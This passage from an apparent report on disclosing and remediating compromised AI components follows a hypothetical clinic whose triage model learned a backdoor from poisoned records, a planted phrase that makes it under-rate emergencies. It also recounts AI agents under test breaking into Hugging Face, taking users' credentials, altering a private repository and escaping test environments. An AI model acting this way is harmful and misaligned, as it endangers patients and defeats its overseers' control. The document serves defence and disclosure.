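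Reports arrive through VINCE, a web platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, the home of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, from the law firm Steptoe, says anyone can report a flaw through VINCE, anonymously if they wish. *Gold Eagle Initiative*, from the law firm McDonald Hopkins, says Gold Eagle isn't available for public use. Both are probably right, because GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* describes Gold Eagle as a tool inside VINCE that sorts reports. The clinic could therefore fill in the form without having access to the tool.

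CISA tells people reporting ordinary vulnerabilities to keep using VINCE, according to a Wiley Rein alert republished by Mondaq. The alert adds that Gold Eagle is not the place to report an active attack. Steptoe notes that reported flaws and suggested fixes later become public on VINCE, so a reporter who wants an embargo should agree on a date first.

The White House (2026) announced at the launch that Gold Eagle was already collecting and ranking flaws. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive found little public information about how it worked, and the experts it interviewed disagreed about its value. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in because private companies were doing the job well. His argument is more convincing for large suppliers with their own security teams than for volunteers who maintain a library.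 Katie Moussouris saw value in removing duplicates and sending each fix to everyone affected, but only if the government does it well. She warned that CERT/CC lacks the analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait for weeks or months. A central store of unpatched flaws would also be very attractive to hackers.

### The SAFE proposal

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of NVIDIA and more than 120 other organisations, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) on 4 August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, the draft covers confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, prompt notice to affected organisations, and joint analysis of the causes. Reviewers would examine the whole system, including the suppliers it depends on. SAFE might then publish tests and detection rules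 that others could reuse.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects near misses to be the most valuable part, because nobody publishes an attack that failed. One example would be planted records that had no effect on the clinic's model. No law would require the clinic to report them.

SAFE was still a draft in August, and its backers had asked the public to help write the rules. They intend to prevent any one supplier from controlling the findings. This will be hardest if someone reports a fault in an accelerator made by NVIDIA, which leads the alliance.

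### Three faults, four channels

| Channel | Altered weights | Poisoned dataset | Faulty accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMF agreement | Yes, if a member finds a threat to frontier models | Yes, if it endangers frontier models; the agreement names data poisoning | Hardware isn't listed, but a fault that let someone read or change a frontier model's weights might count |
| AI-ISAC | Probably, once it exists | Probably, once it exists | Depends on its rules |
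| Gold Eagle | No, unless a software flaw let the intruder in | No; there is no software to patch | Yes for a bug in a driver, probably for one in firmware; a poor fit for a weakness in the memory itself |
| SAFE | Yes, under the draft | Yes, as a fault in something the system depends on | Probably, though the draft doesn't mention chips |

None of the four is a good place to send the clinic's report today. The two that best fit a poisoned public dataset, the AI-ISAC and SAFE, are still only planned. Gold Eagle is running but was built for flaws in code, and the FMF's agreement is closed to the clinic. A bug in a library that loads weight files would be much easier to report, since it has a maintainer, a patch and usually a CVE number.

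Older channels also take AI cases, which makes the gaps less serious than they look. CISA accepts them under its playbook, CERT/CC can try to reach a supplier who doesn't answer, and Health-ISAC connects hospitals and other health organisations. However, CISA has become harder to approach. According to an industry source in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), staff cuts had left companies unsure whom to share threat information with.

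### When the law requires a report

Five sets of rules matter most for AI components. They differ more in whom they cover than in how fast they want an answer.

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties from 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers of software and hardware on the EU market | A flaw that attackers are already using, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | First warning in 24 hours, details in 72, a final report later | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Teams in other EU countries normally see it; the first team can delay this on security grounds |
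| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | A serious incident, including a serious security breach | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a security breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | EU law protects trade secrets in the report |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers who used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from public records requests, but the state may pass it to other governments |
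| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers above the same threshold with revenue over $500 million | Largely the same as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Probably similar to California's |
| US CIRCIA rule, not yet in force | Critical infrastructure organisations that the final rule will define | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours for an incident, 24 for a payment | CISA | Exempt from freedom of information requests, with limits on use by regulators |

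CISA sent the final rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and it was still there on 11 November (MeriTalk, 2026). On 9 November, CISA improved its voluntary form, which now asks more detailed questions about how an intruder worked, in standard terms that make it easier to match reports from different victims. The form doesn't change anyone's duties.

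The Cyber Resilience Act is the only one of the five that clearly covers accelerators. A maker has to report a flaw once there is reliable evidence that a malicious person has exploited it. GPUThor describes attacks on cards that the researchers owned or had rented, so the paper alone wouldn't require a report. If a criminal used the same method against a cloud provider's customers, the maker would have to send its first warning within 24 hours of finding out. It would also have to inform affected users, which the clinic would probably find more useful than a report to an agency.

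It is less clear how the act applies to weights and datasets. It defines software as computer code, which may or may not include a file of numbers. It also exempts free software supplied outside commercial activity, so a volunteer's public dataset probably falls outside the act on both grounds.

### Which rules cover stolen or altered weights

| Rule | Weights stolen | Weights altered | Harm needed before the duty applies |
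|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Doubtful, unless the theft also endangers users of the product | Probably, if the weights are part of a product on the market | A serious threat to the product's security is enough |
| EU code of practice | Yes, explicitly | Very probably, as a serious security breach | None beyond the breach |
| SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Somebody has died or suffered bodily injury as a result |
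| RAISE Act | Probably as in California | Probably as in California | Probably as in California |
| CIRCIA | Probably, if the owner is covered and the loss is substantial | The same | A substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, which the final rule will define |

California's condition greatly weakens the duty to report, because stealing weights hurts nobody at first. If a thief copied a leading developer's weights and used them quietly for a year, SB 53's provision on theft would not require a report. Another provision covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by events such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or damage above $1 billion. By the time such harm occurred, a warning about the theft would be far too late. A company listed on an American exchange might have to tell its investors sooner, because securities rules require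 notice of important cyber incidents.

New York's legislature first passed a broader version that would have required a report when stolen weights showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been harmed. The governor and the legislature then rewrote the act, largely following California's definitions, so the final duty to report probably depends on injury, as California's does.

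The European code is much more useful here because it calls for a report within five days of a serious breach, including theft of the weights, whether or not anyone was harmed. But signing it is voluntary. The EU's AI Act, which is binding, defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as death, serious injury or disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations.

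The clinic's base model falls well below these thresholds. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text. If the developer trained the model's 7 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, training took about 6 × 10²³ operations, which is one-sixteenth of the European threshold and less than a hundredth of California's. Most models on public registries are smaller still, so these laws leave out nearly all the components that organisations download.

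Exempting small developers from a legal duty to report is reasonable, because most of their faults harm few people and a large volume of reports would make the important ones hard to find. The injury condition is harder to defend, because a developer that has just lost its weights knows enough to report the loss within a few days, and the authorities would receive very few such reports.

### One central body, a fusion centre or linked groups

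*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a single government coordinator. Developers and researchers would send it evidence that a model had dangerous abilities, and it would forward the important reports to agencies able to respond. Congress would appoint the coordinator, and each type of risk would have a lead agency. The proposal concerns what models can do rather than faulty components, but the same arrangement could carry a report about altered weights. The paper does not aim to stop other exchanges, and describes the coordinator as a "floor" that ensures a minimum of sharing.

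The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation would give CISA a similar central role. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes the group's August 2026 report, which calls on the government to designate AI, including model weights, chips and data centres, as critical infrastructure. The designation would give companies access to free security services and threat intelligence. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, predicted that agencies would fight over which of them would lead.

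The main advantage of one central body is that a reporter needs to know only one address. The body can also notice when separate organizations, such as a hospital in Ohio and a bank in Texas, report the same dataset. But it becomes a bottleneck if it lacks staff and a target for attackers if it stores unpublished flaws. Experts raised both objections to Gold Eagle, which handles only part of the problem.

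A fusion centre would bring government and company staff together to combine secret intelligence with what companies see on their own systems. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) uses the dispute over Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as its main example. The government forced Anthropic to take the models down on 12 June 2026 over what the company called a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic restored access after reaching an agreement with the government on 30 June. Hersman blames the lack of an established process and a shared set of facts, and calls the episode a "pickup game". She is most worried about future models that could help people make biological weapons, because information about who might want to make them is highly classified.

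Of the component problems, such a centre would help most with stolen weights. An intelligence agency might learn from a secret source that a foreign group holds a company's weights. If the company had employees with security clearances, the agency could tell them and they could check the right logs. But those employees may not be allowed to tell the engineer who could close the intruder's route. A dataset maintainer or small clinic will have no cleared staff, so the centre would need to produce unclassified warnings quickly.

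The third option is to let several groups specialise and pass reports to one another. This is already happening with software flaws, for which IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation, and the security firm Chainguard have each launched a coordination project. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, told Cybersecurity Dive that he expects every flaw to need "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". People are more likely to use a group they trust, and a break-in at one group exposes only part of the information. But a report can go unhandled when each group assumes that another has dealt with it.

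For faulty components, linked groups with one shared intake point open to anyone seem the best choice. The people who find poisoned datasets, chip faults and stolen models have little in common, and one office is unlikely to have experts in all three. But they need somewhere to send a report when they don't know which group should receive it. VINCE comes closest to that now because anyone may use it, but it would need rules for weights and datasets, money for more analysts, and an obligation to forward reports it can't handle. A small fusion centre could deal with the few cases that involve secret intelligence.

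Near misses probably need to be handled separately from legally required reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries and considers mandatory reporting thresholds, voluntary channels and whether a regulator should run the system. In American aviation, airlines must report accidents to the authorities, but pilots can describe near misses confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them.

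### Washington's new task force

In October 2026, Donald Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, critical infrastructure organisations and civil society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). Geller noted again a month later that CISA was absent from the discussions. Its absence is odd because the order behind Gold Eagle gives the agency a role and companies already send it their reports.

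The task force met on 12 November and discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. It also considered how to encourage critical infrastructure companies to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. It has not announced a standard or an address for sending reports.

Recent events support a firm reporting deadline for developers. CNA reports that, after an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI and other companies disclosed further cases in which agents had broken out of their testing environments. They often disclosed these cases weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. A company that delays news of its own model's behaviour may also delay news of altered weights, although these cases didn't involve compromised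 components.

### Free-riding and competition law

Suppose six companies can each report one incident a year. Each report costs the company that writes it $20,000 in staff and legal time and saves each of the other five $10,000. If all six report, each spends $20,000 and gains $50,000 from the others' reports. A company that stays silent while the other five report still gains $50,000 and spends nothing. If every company stays silent for this reason, all six are worse off than if they had all reported.

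A group can require members to contribute, but this favours large companies. A developer with two engineers may never find anything worth reporting, although it needs the warnings more than anyone. It would be fairer to ask members to report what they find and to check their systems when a warning arrives. Companies also stop sharing when they fear a penalty, a lawsuit or a lost advantage over competitors, according to the FMF's brief. Anonymous reports help with the fear of penalties and lawsuits, though in a group of six it may be easy to guess the sender.

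Competition law is a concern because the members are rivals. They can safely tell one another that a dataset contains planted records and share the hashes. If they then agreed to stop buying from its supplier, the supplier could accuse them of a boycott. Each member should therefore decide separately whether to keep buying. The FMF has built legal safeguards for its members, and the 2015 Act offers an antitrust exemption while it remains in force.

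Government meetings carry similar risks. The Department of Homeland Security has started a forum called ANCHOR-CI to replace an earlier council where infrastructure companies discussed threats. The forum lacks the old council's liability protections, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, argues that companies relied on those protections to speak openly. The organisation's members may say less in a group and prefer to send a written report that a lawyer has checked.

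### Small developers and other countries

Most people who make AI components belong to none of these groups. A White House official said Gold Eagle's partners include developers of open-source AI models but didn't name them, according to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. A person who fine-tunes models at home is unlikely to be among them. Registries could help, because they already have a way to contact every uploader. A registry that belonged to one of the groups could pass on the group's warnings, so thousands of people wouldn't have to join.

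National channels also work poorly for components that cross borders within minutes. A German maintainer might publish a dataset that a Chinese developer uses to train a model, which an American clinic then downloads. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, European response teams share reports with one another, but the act doesn't guarantee that the clinic will be told.

The laws of the supplier's country can also affect who reads a report. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to send details of flaws to the government within two days of learning about them. A researcher who privately reports a weakness to a Chinese supplier may therefore also be informing the Chinese state before there is a fix. Keeping quiet would leave the supplier's users exposed, so it is usually better to report the flaw without including any working attack the supplier doesn't need, and to warn users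 soon afterwards.

The most dependable way to reach users abroad is to publish a notice with the component's hash and clear instructions. National response teams can translate and forward it, and the sender doesn't need to know who the users are.

### A decision table

The first report should go to whoever can stop the harm at its source. Other channels are useful for reaching more users or getting an answer from a supplier who has stopped responding.

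| Finding | Report first to | Then consider | Legal duty to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered or malicious file on a registry | The registry, and the developer whose name is on the file | CISA, if somebody has loaded it | The Cyber Resilience Act, for a commercial supplier |
| Poisoned dataset | Its maintainer | An ISAC whose members may use it; CERT/CC if the maintainer doesn't answer | Usually none, unless a product is affected or somebody has come to harm |
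| Bug in a library that loads models | Its maintainer | VINCE, particularly if several suppliers have to fix it | The Cyber Resilience Act, if attackers are using the bug |
| Faulty or vulnerable accelerator | The chip's maker, and the cloud provider if it is rented | CERT/CC | The same |
| Stolen private weights | The owner's security team and its lawyers | The FBI and CISA; the FMF, for a member | The EU code; SB 53 and, from January, the RAISE Act, if somebody has died or been injured |
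| Near miss with no damage | The component's supplier | An ISAC now; SAFE if it opens | None |
| Serious harm to a person | Emergency services, if the danger continues | The supplier and other users | Rules for the sector, such as those on medical devices |

Sending a report to all of these organisations at once leads several offices to repeat the same tests. If the clinic contacts more than one, it should tell each who else has the report and who is coordinating.

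### Where the clinic sends its report

The clinic is in the United States and uses the model only for its own patients. Its finding belongs in the second row of the table.

| Recipient | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's maintainer | Full report on 7 September | Only the maintainer can withdraw revision 14 |
| Health-ISAC | Shorter version on 9 September, with permission to send it to all members | Other hospitals may have trained on the same data |
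| CERT/CC, through VINCE | Only if the maintainer hasn't answered by 9 September | It may be able to reach the maintainer or help coordinate a warning |
| CISA | Shorter version on 9 September, marked as voluntary | It may know of similar reports from other sectors |
| Gold Eagle | Nothing | The dataset contains no software flaw |
| The FMF, the AI-ISAC and SAFE | Nothing | The first is closed to the clinic and the others aren't running |
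| California, New York and the EU's AI Office | Nothing | The clinic hasn't trained a frontier model |

The clinic should call Health-ISAC before sending anything, especially if it isn't a member, and ask how the centre treats a TLP:AMBER report. They may disagree about whether every member counts as a client under that label, so adding a sentence that explicitly permits sharing with members avoids a delay.

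Different facts would change the clinic's plan. If the maintainer had replied that the records came from a faulty import, the clinic would still tell Health-ISAC, since other hospitals' models could be just as dangerous, but would have less reason to involve CISA. If the clinic were selling its model to hospitals in Europe, it would need to ask a lawyer that day whether the Cyber Resilience Act or medical device rules applied.

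The clinic also has to find out whether the model has already hurt anyone. Staff should search past messages for the planted phrase and check how long each of those patients waited. If any were seriously harmed, American rules may require the clinic to report it within ten working days, provided that the software counts as a medical device and the rules cover that kind of clinic. The report would describe a patient's injury, and its reader may not know about revision 14, so the clinic should put the advisory's number on the form.

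## Tracing affected models, warning users and withdrawing components

The maintainer's advisory of 14 September names one revision of one dataset, and every organisation that reads it has to work out whether its own systems are affected. Most will find that they aren't, and with good records they can confirm this in minutes. The rest have to find every model that came from the dataset, stop using those models where they could hurt someone, build replacements and check that they work.

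### From an advisory to a list of affected systems

The search starts with the hash and commit in the advisory, which a program can compare with the organisation's AI bills of materials. A match on the name alone needs further checking. If the records are complete and nothing matches, the organisation can close the task. If the records don't list any training data, the organisation should enter "unknown" rather than "not affected".

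Records are needed to trace the models trained on revision 14 of the dataset. Searching the disks would find forgotten copies of that revision but not the models, because a weights file doesn't contain the dataset's hash.

Once the organisation has found an affected model, it uses the records to trace what people made from that model and where they run it. This includes fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions, and copies in backups, on laptops and inside containers. It should also ask everyone it gave the model to whether they passed it on.

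The clinic shouldn't wait for this search to finish before taking the first model off risky work. A false alarm would mean losing a few days of staff time to reading messages, but a compromised model could hide an emergency on any day it stays in use. Someone should keep one copy of the affected file offline as evidence, since deleting every copy would make later tests impossible.

### Where 16,977 flagged models ended up

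The study by Nguyen and colleagues gives an idea of how much there is to trace. In January 2026 they took all 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's database listed as unsafe. They searched public code on GitHub for each model's exact name and downloaded every file that contained it. They also used Hugging Face's data to find models whose declared parent was a flagged model, and Spaces (applications hosted on the site) whose code mentioned one.

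| Where they looked | Flagged models found there | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages built from that code | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Declared derivatives | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models with 22,963 downloads |
| Hosted applications | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

A few models account for many of the mentions and derivatives. The most mentioned model, a tiny test model that Hugging Face publishes, appears in 350 repositories, mainly in automated tests. Four models are the parents of 206 of the 419 derivatives.

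Of the flagged models, 3,765 declared a parent, but only 57 of these had a parent that was also flagged. Many parents may never have been scanned. It also seems likely that most of the unsafe files were created when someone fine-tuned a clean model and saved the result as a pickle file. Warnings passed only from parent to child would miss those files. Learned faults such as the clinic's, however, can pass from parent to child in any file format, because the child starts with its parent's weights.

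The most widely used flagged model, apart from test models, is distilbert-student, the sentiment classifier with 655,000 downloads. Its name appears 594 times in public code. One project that mentions it is activepieces, a tool for automating office tasks. Its developers use the model in their Hugging Face plug-in and publish container images built from the same code. Five repositories in all ship images containing the model, and a company that installs one of these images may never see the model's name.

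Only four of the 24 models fine-tuned from distilbert-student had moved to the safer Safetensors format, and most of the 24 had no scan result. Together, the 24 models had 11,925 downloads, about half the total for all 419 derivatives. An operator who responded to the warning by replacing distilbert-student with one of its descendants would therefore probably still have the kind of file that triggered it.

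### What developers check before loading a model

Nguyen and colleagues then examined how developers load these models. They took 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, leaving out test files, and replaced each flagged model's name with the same marker. A program turned each file into a graph showing where the marker's value went, and a second program looked for shapes that recurred across projects. It found 809 patterns, which the researchers reduced to 195 and sorted into four groups:

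- The developer passes the name straight to a function that downloads or loads the model.
- The developer first stores the name in a variable.
- The name passes through a function that the developer wrote.
- A condition decides whether to load the model, for instance if there is no saved copy yet.

None of the patterns checked a hash, a signature or the publisher's identity. Any conditions they contained determined only which model to load or when to load it.

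This is good evidence that checking is rare, but weaker evidence that it never happens. The mining program kept only the 50 most frequent patterns for each software framework, so it would have missed a check that only a few projects made. It would also have missed checks in separate download scripts. The researchers say their results don't mean validation is entirely absent.

They also compared each model's flag with the way the code loaded it, for the frameworks where this made sense. In 553 of 554 cases, the code used a loading function open to the reported problem without switching on a safeguard. In 261 of these, a safeguard existed but the developer had left it out or turned it off. I don't think this shows that all 553 programs were exploitable. PyTorch, for example, has blocked arbitrary code by default since version 2.6, so leaving out its safety setting is mostly dangerous on older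 versions.

All the study's flags come from one scanning database, and scanners often flag harmless files. A mention in code also does not prove that anybody ran the model, let alone that an attacker exploited it. But the search missed private code, names that a program assembles while running, and derivatives that declare no parent. It also excluded poisoned data, so a model like the clinic's would not have been among the 16,977.

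### Inferring a parent that nobody declared

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face document no parent model. Some of them have no parent, but the field for naming one is optional and nobody verifies it.

Investigators can often identify a model's undocumented parent from its weights, because fine-tuning usually changes the parent's weights only slightly. Bin Adil and Aamir take a sample of a model's weights as a fingerprint and compare it with the fingerprints of possible parents. They tested 15 real models against eight candidate parents, for a total of 120 pairs, 13 of which were true parent and child. The method correctly identified all 13 and raised no false alarms on the other 107.

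Those are perfect scores on a small test. Even if the 107 pairs were independent, which they aren't, finding no false alarms among them would only rule out a false-alarm rate above about 2.8%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, comparing one compromised model with 100,000 others would produce about 2,800 false matches. The publishers in the test had also documented their models' parents, so they had no reason to disguise where the models came from.

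In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) tested whether a method can tell a model's descendants from distilled models, which imitate another model's answers without copying its weights. This distinction matters in a dispute. The method scored every fine-tuned, pruned or compressed descendant higher than any independent or distilled model. The main tests used small networks and GPT-2, an old language model, but the method also correctly classified ten public versions of Meta's LLaMA-2, three as related and seven as unrelated. It works only when the two models have compatible designs.

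A distilled model may have picked up the fault from the answers it was trained on, and comparing weights would not reveal that.

A high score also doesn't show which of two related models came first. *Witness Overlap* (2026) uses a third relative to infer the order. Suppose fine-tuning has moved the weights of a parent's two children equally far in unrelated directions. From the parent, the directions to the two children are at right angles, so their overlap (the cosine of the angle) is 0. From either child, the directions to the parent and to the other child are 45 degrees apart, so the overlap is about 0.71. The method therefore picks the model with the lower overlap as the parent. Real models won't fit this example so neatly, and a dated upload record is better evidence if there is one.

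If the weights are private, an investigator has to use the model's output. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) relies on a model's tendency to assign unusually high probabilities to its own training examples, which its descendants partly inherit. The method gives each model the same examples, records the probabilities, and rebuilds the family tree from them. When it used held-out examples, it did better on 25 test trees than every other method in the comparison. Because it needs probabilities, it can't be used on a service that returns only text.

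Having the right examples also helps. An earlier method needed the fine-tuning data, which *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) notes a malicious publisher is unlikely to hand over. The clinic doesn't have this problem because revision 14 is public. If a stranger's model assigns unusually high probability to those records, it may have been trained on them directly or derived from a model that was. The test can't easily distinguish the two cases, but this hardly matters for a warning about data, since the model needs attention either way.

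### What Hugging Face told its users in July

A registry that suffers an intrusion has to warn people before it knows which components, if any, are affected. Hugging Face was in this position in July 2026 and published its first notice on 16 July, three days after cutting off the intruder.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and it made the stronger claim that its container images and published packages were "verified clean". It said it hadn't finished checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. It advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

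The notice also described a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, but not how the company had checked the models. The later accounts filled in some of this:

| Date and source | What it said about tampering | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July, Hugging Face | No evidence of changes to public models, datasets or applications; images and packages clean | Analysis of the intruder's actions; method of checking not explained |
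| 21 July, OpenAI | Nothing about hosted components; the intruder was a group of OpenAI's own models under test | OpenAI's investigation, with Hugging Face |
| 27 July, Hugging Face | The intruder could write to source code, but a review found no unauthorised changes; images and packages unaltered | Review of the code's history; comparison with expected hashes |
| 26 August, OpenAI | The models did change a private code repository, but the change never reached a release | OpenAI's reconstruction, with outside advisers validating key findings |

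OpenAI (2026) made its attribution five days after the first notice. According to its later technical report, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July among files its models had stored elsewhere, and asked for them to be cancelled. OpenAI writes that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its own response. The two companies used the credentials as indicators of compromise and recognised that they were investigating the same event. Hugging Face was right not to wait for the attribution, because users needed to replace their tokens whoever the intruder was.

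According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face's second account confirmed that the intruder had write access to the software supply chain, which the first notice hadn't mentioned. Users therefore learned that an alteration had been possible. They also had better reason to believe that none had occurred, because Hugging Face had compared the images and packages with their expected hashes. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* also distinguishes the finding that no unauthorised package shipped from the question of whether anyone could have shipped one.

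On 30 July, Hugging Face also corrected its description of five customer datasets. It had said they held the answers to a test, but now said only that their names and files suggested a connection. The change was small, but Hugging Face dated it, so readers could see what had changed.

The August report seems to contradict the July one. noze reports that Hugging Face found no unauthorised commits or branches, while OpenAI writes that its models modified a private repository and proposed a change, which somebody closed before it was merged. Hugging Face most likely meant changes that survived in the code. OpenAI also describes a model using a public dataset repository to store private data, but doesn't identify the repository's owner. If it belonged to an ordinary user, the intruder did alter something public, though perhaps nothing that anybody would train on.

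Statements about users' models are harder to verify than statements about Hugging Face's own packages, because the company knows what its packages should contain but not what a user meant to upload. A change made with a stolen token also looks like the owner's. Such changes were possible, because OpenAI found that one of its models had collected 14 users' credentials and confirmed that the credentials gave write access. Only those users could say whether each change that week was theirs, so the advice to review recent activity was more important than it sounded.

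Independent confirmation is still limited. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, published a 91-page review on 26 August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, and they concentrated on how the models worked together, so their review is not an audit of the files on the registry. Hugging Face's timeline also has gaps, since it covers the actions "that we were able to recover", as quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

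On balance, there is good evidence that nobody altered the packages, and weaker evidence that nobody altered the more than two million hosted models. A user with old records could check one particular model more conclusively than either company could. The clinic, for example, had hashed its base model's four files in March. If it had downloaded them again on 16 July and the hashes had matched, it would have known within minutes that those files were unchanged.

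### Warning, removal, replacement and retraining

Hugging Face knew of no component it needed to withdraw. When a component is bad, its publisher and the registry have four remedies, each of which leaves a different group of people exposed.

| Remedy | Who can apply it | What it does | Whom it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning label | The registry or publisher | Informs people who open the page | Anyone whose software fetches the model by name |
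| Removal | The registry or publisher | Stops new downloads from that page | Everyone who already has a copy |
| Replacement | The publisher, then each user | Offers a clean version | Users who stay on the old version, and users of derivatives |
| Retraining | Whoever trained the affected model | Produces a model that never learned the fault | Users of the old model and its derivatives |

A warning label on a model's page is quick to add and does no harm if the alarm is false. But developers can miss a label added after they choose the model, because their programs then download it without showing them the page. Nguyen and colleagues suggest putting the warning in the download function, so that a program requesting a flagged model stops or asks for approval. Tools exist to check the libraries in ordinary software projects for known flaws, but they found no mature equivalent for models. They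 also want machine-readable vulnerability records that registries could pass from a parent model to the models derived from it.

Removal is clearly right for models that contain malware. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes a model that gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer. Hugging Face took the model down within two days of the researchers' report.

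A registry can delete its own copy of a model, but not copies that others have downloaded, such as one on a hospital's server. Download programs usually keep a local copy, so an application may keep using the model for months before anyone notices that its page is gone. Other people may have converted the model and uploaded it under a new name, or built it into a container. The registry may not know whom to warn, because people can download public models without an account. Similarly, when LAION reissued its dataset, models already trained on the old version did not change.

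Blocking the files and keeping the page, with the advisory at the top, is better than deleting the whole page. Deleting it removes the warning and the hashes that people with a copy would need, and a stranger may then be able to take over the account's name if the registry allows it.

Even an owner who controls every copy of a model can miss one when withdrawing it in an emergency. After the July intrusion, OpenAI set out to withdraw the unreleased research model mainly responsible. According to OpenAI, staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work using that family of models and locked the weights away. On 25 July the company also stopped training and using the derivatives. On 29 July it found another saved version still in operation. A volunteer who publishes a dataset doesn't control the copies other people have downloaded, so can't expect a complete recall.

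Replacing a compromised file with a clean version doesn't reach users who have fixed their software to an exact revision. Fixing the revision is good practice because it protects them from a file swapped by a stranger, but it also makes them depend on the advisory more than other users do.

Retraining from a clean ancestor is the most dependable remedy for a fault that a model has learned. Further training of the affected model on clean data may only weaken the backdoor. The amount of computation needed for retraining depends on where the fault entered. One pass through 200,000 messages of 200 tokens takes the clinic about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per weight for each token. Training the base model took about 350,000 times as much. The clinic can redo its own training, but if somebody had poisoned the base model, its users would have to wait for the developer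 to fix it or switch to a different model.

### The clinic's three derivatives

The clinic stopped using Message sorter 1.0 for urgent messages as soon as its tests showed the backdoor. It already has a replacement, the model it fine-tuned on the data without the 250 records, which is identical to revision 15. The clinic names this model Message sorter 1.1 and puts it into service after also checking its ratings on ordinary messages.

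Its records show that it gave version 1.0 to one other organisation, the second clinic. That clinic fine-tuned version 1.0 on 5,000 of its own patients' messages, and its contractor made a second model by compressing version 1.0 to four bits for use on 12 laptops. Each of these models has a record that gives its parent's name and hash. Without those records, a search for Message sorter 1.0's hash would have found neither model.

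A search of the registry finds a third candidate, "inbox-helper". It has the same design as the clinic's base model and gives the same urgency ratings, but its page lists no parent model or training data. The clinic downloads it and subtracts the base model's weights, which leaves only what fine-tuning changed. It does the same with Message sorter 1.0 and compares the two sets of changes. The overlap is 0.68, whereas for three unrelated models fine-tuned from the same base it is never above 0.03.

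Subtracting the base first is essential. Otherwise, all five models would look closely related, because they share a base model that nobody suspects.

The clinic also checks whether inbox-helper contains the changes from the second clinic's fine-tuning, and finds no overlap, which suggests that no patients' messages went into a public model. The upload is dated June and Message sorter 1.0 is dated 3 March, so Message sorter 1.0 almost certainly came first. Somebody, perhaps at the contractor, fine-tuned a copy and published it.

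The two clinics run the same 100 invented emergencies through each model to check whether the backdoor survived, because a model's ancestry alone doesn't show this. They run the tests on their own machines, so no one else learns the trigger phrase.

| Model | Declared parent | Rated urgent without the phrase | Rated urgent with it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second clinic's version | Message sorter 1.0 | 97 | 38 | Fine-tune version 1.1 on the same 5,000 messages |
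| Four-bit copy | Message sorter 1.0 | 95 | 9 | Convert version 1.1 and replace the file on every laptop |
| inbox-helper | None | 94 | 15 | Ask the uploader to withdraw it, then the registry |
| Message sorter 1.1 | The base model | 96 | 96 | None needed |

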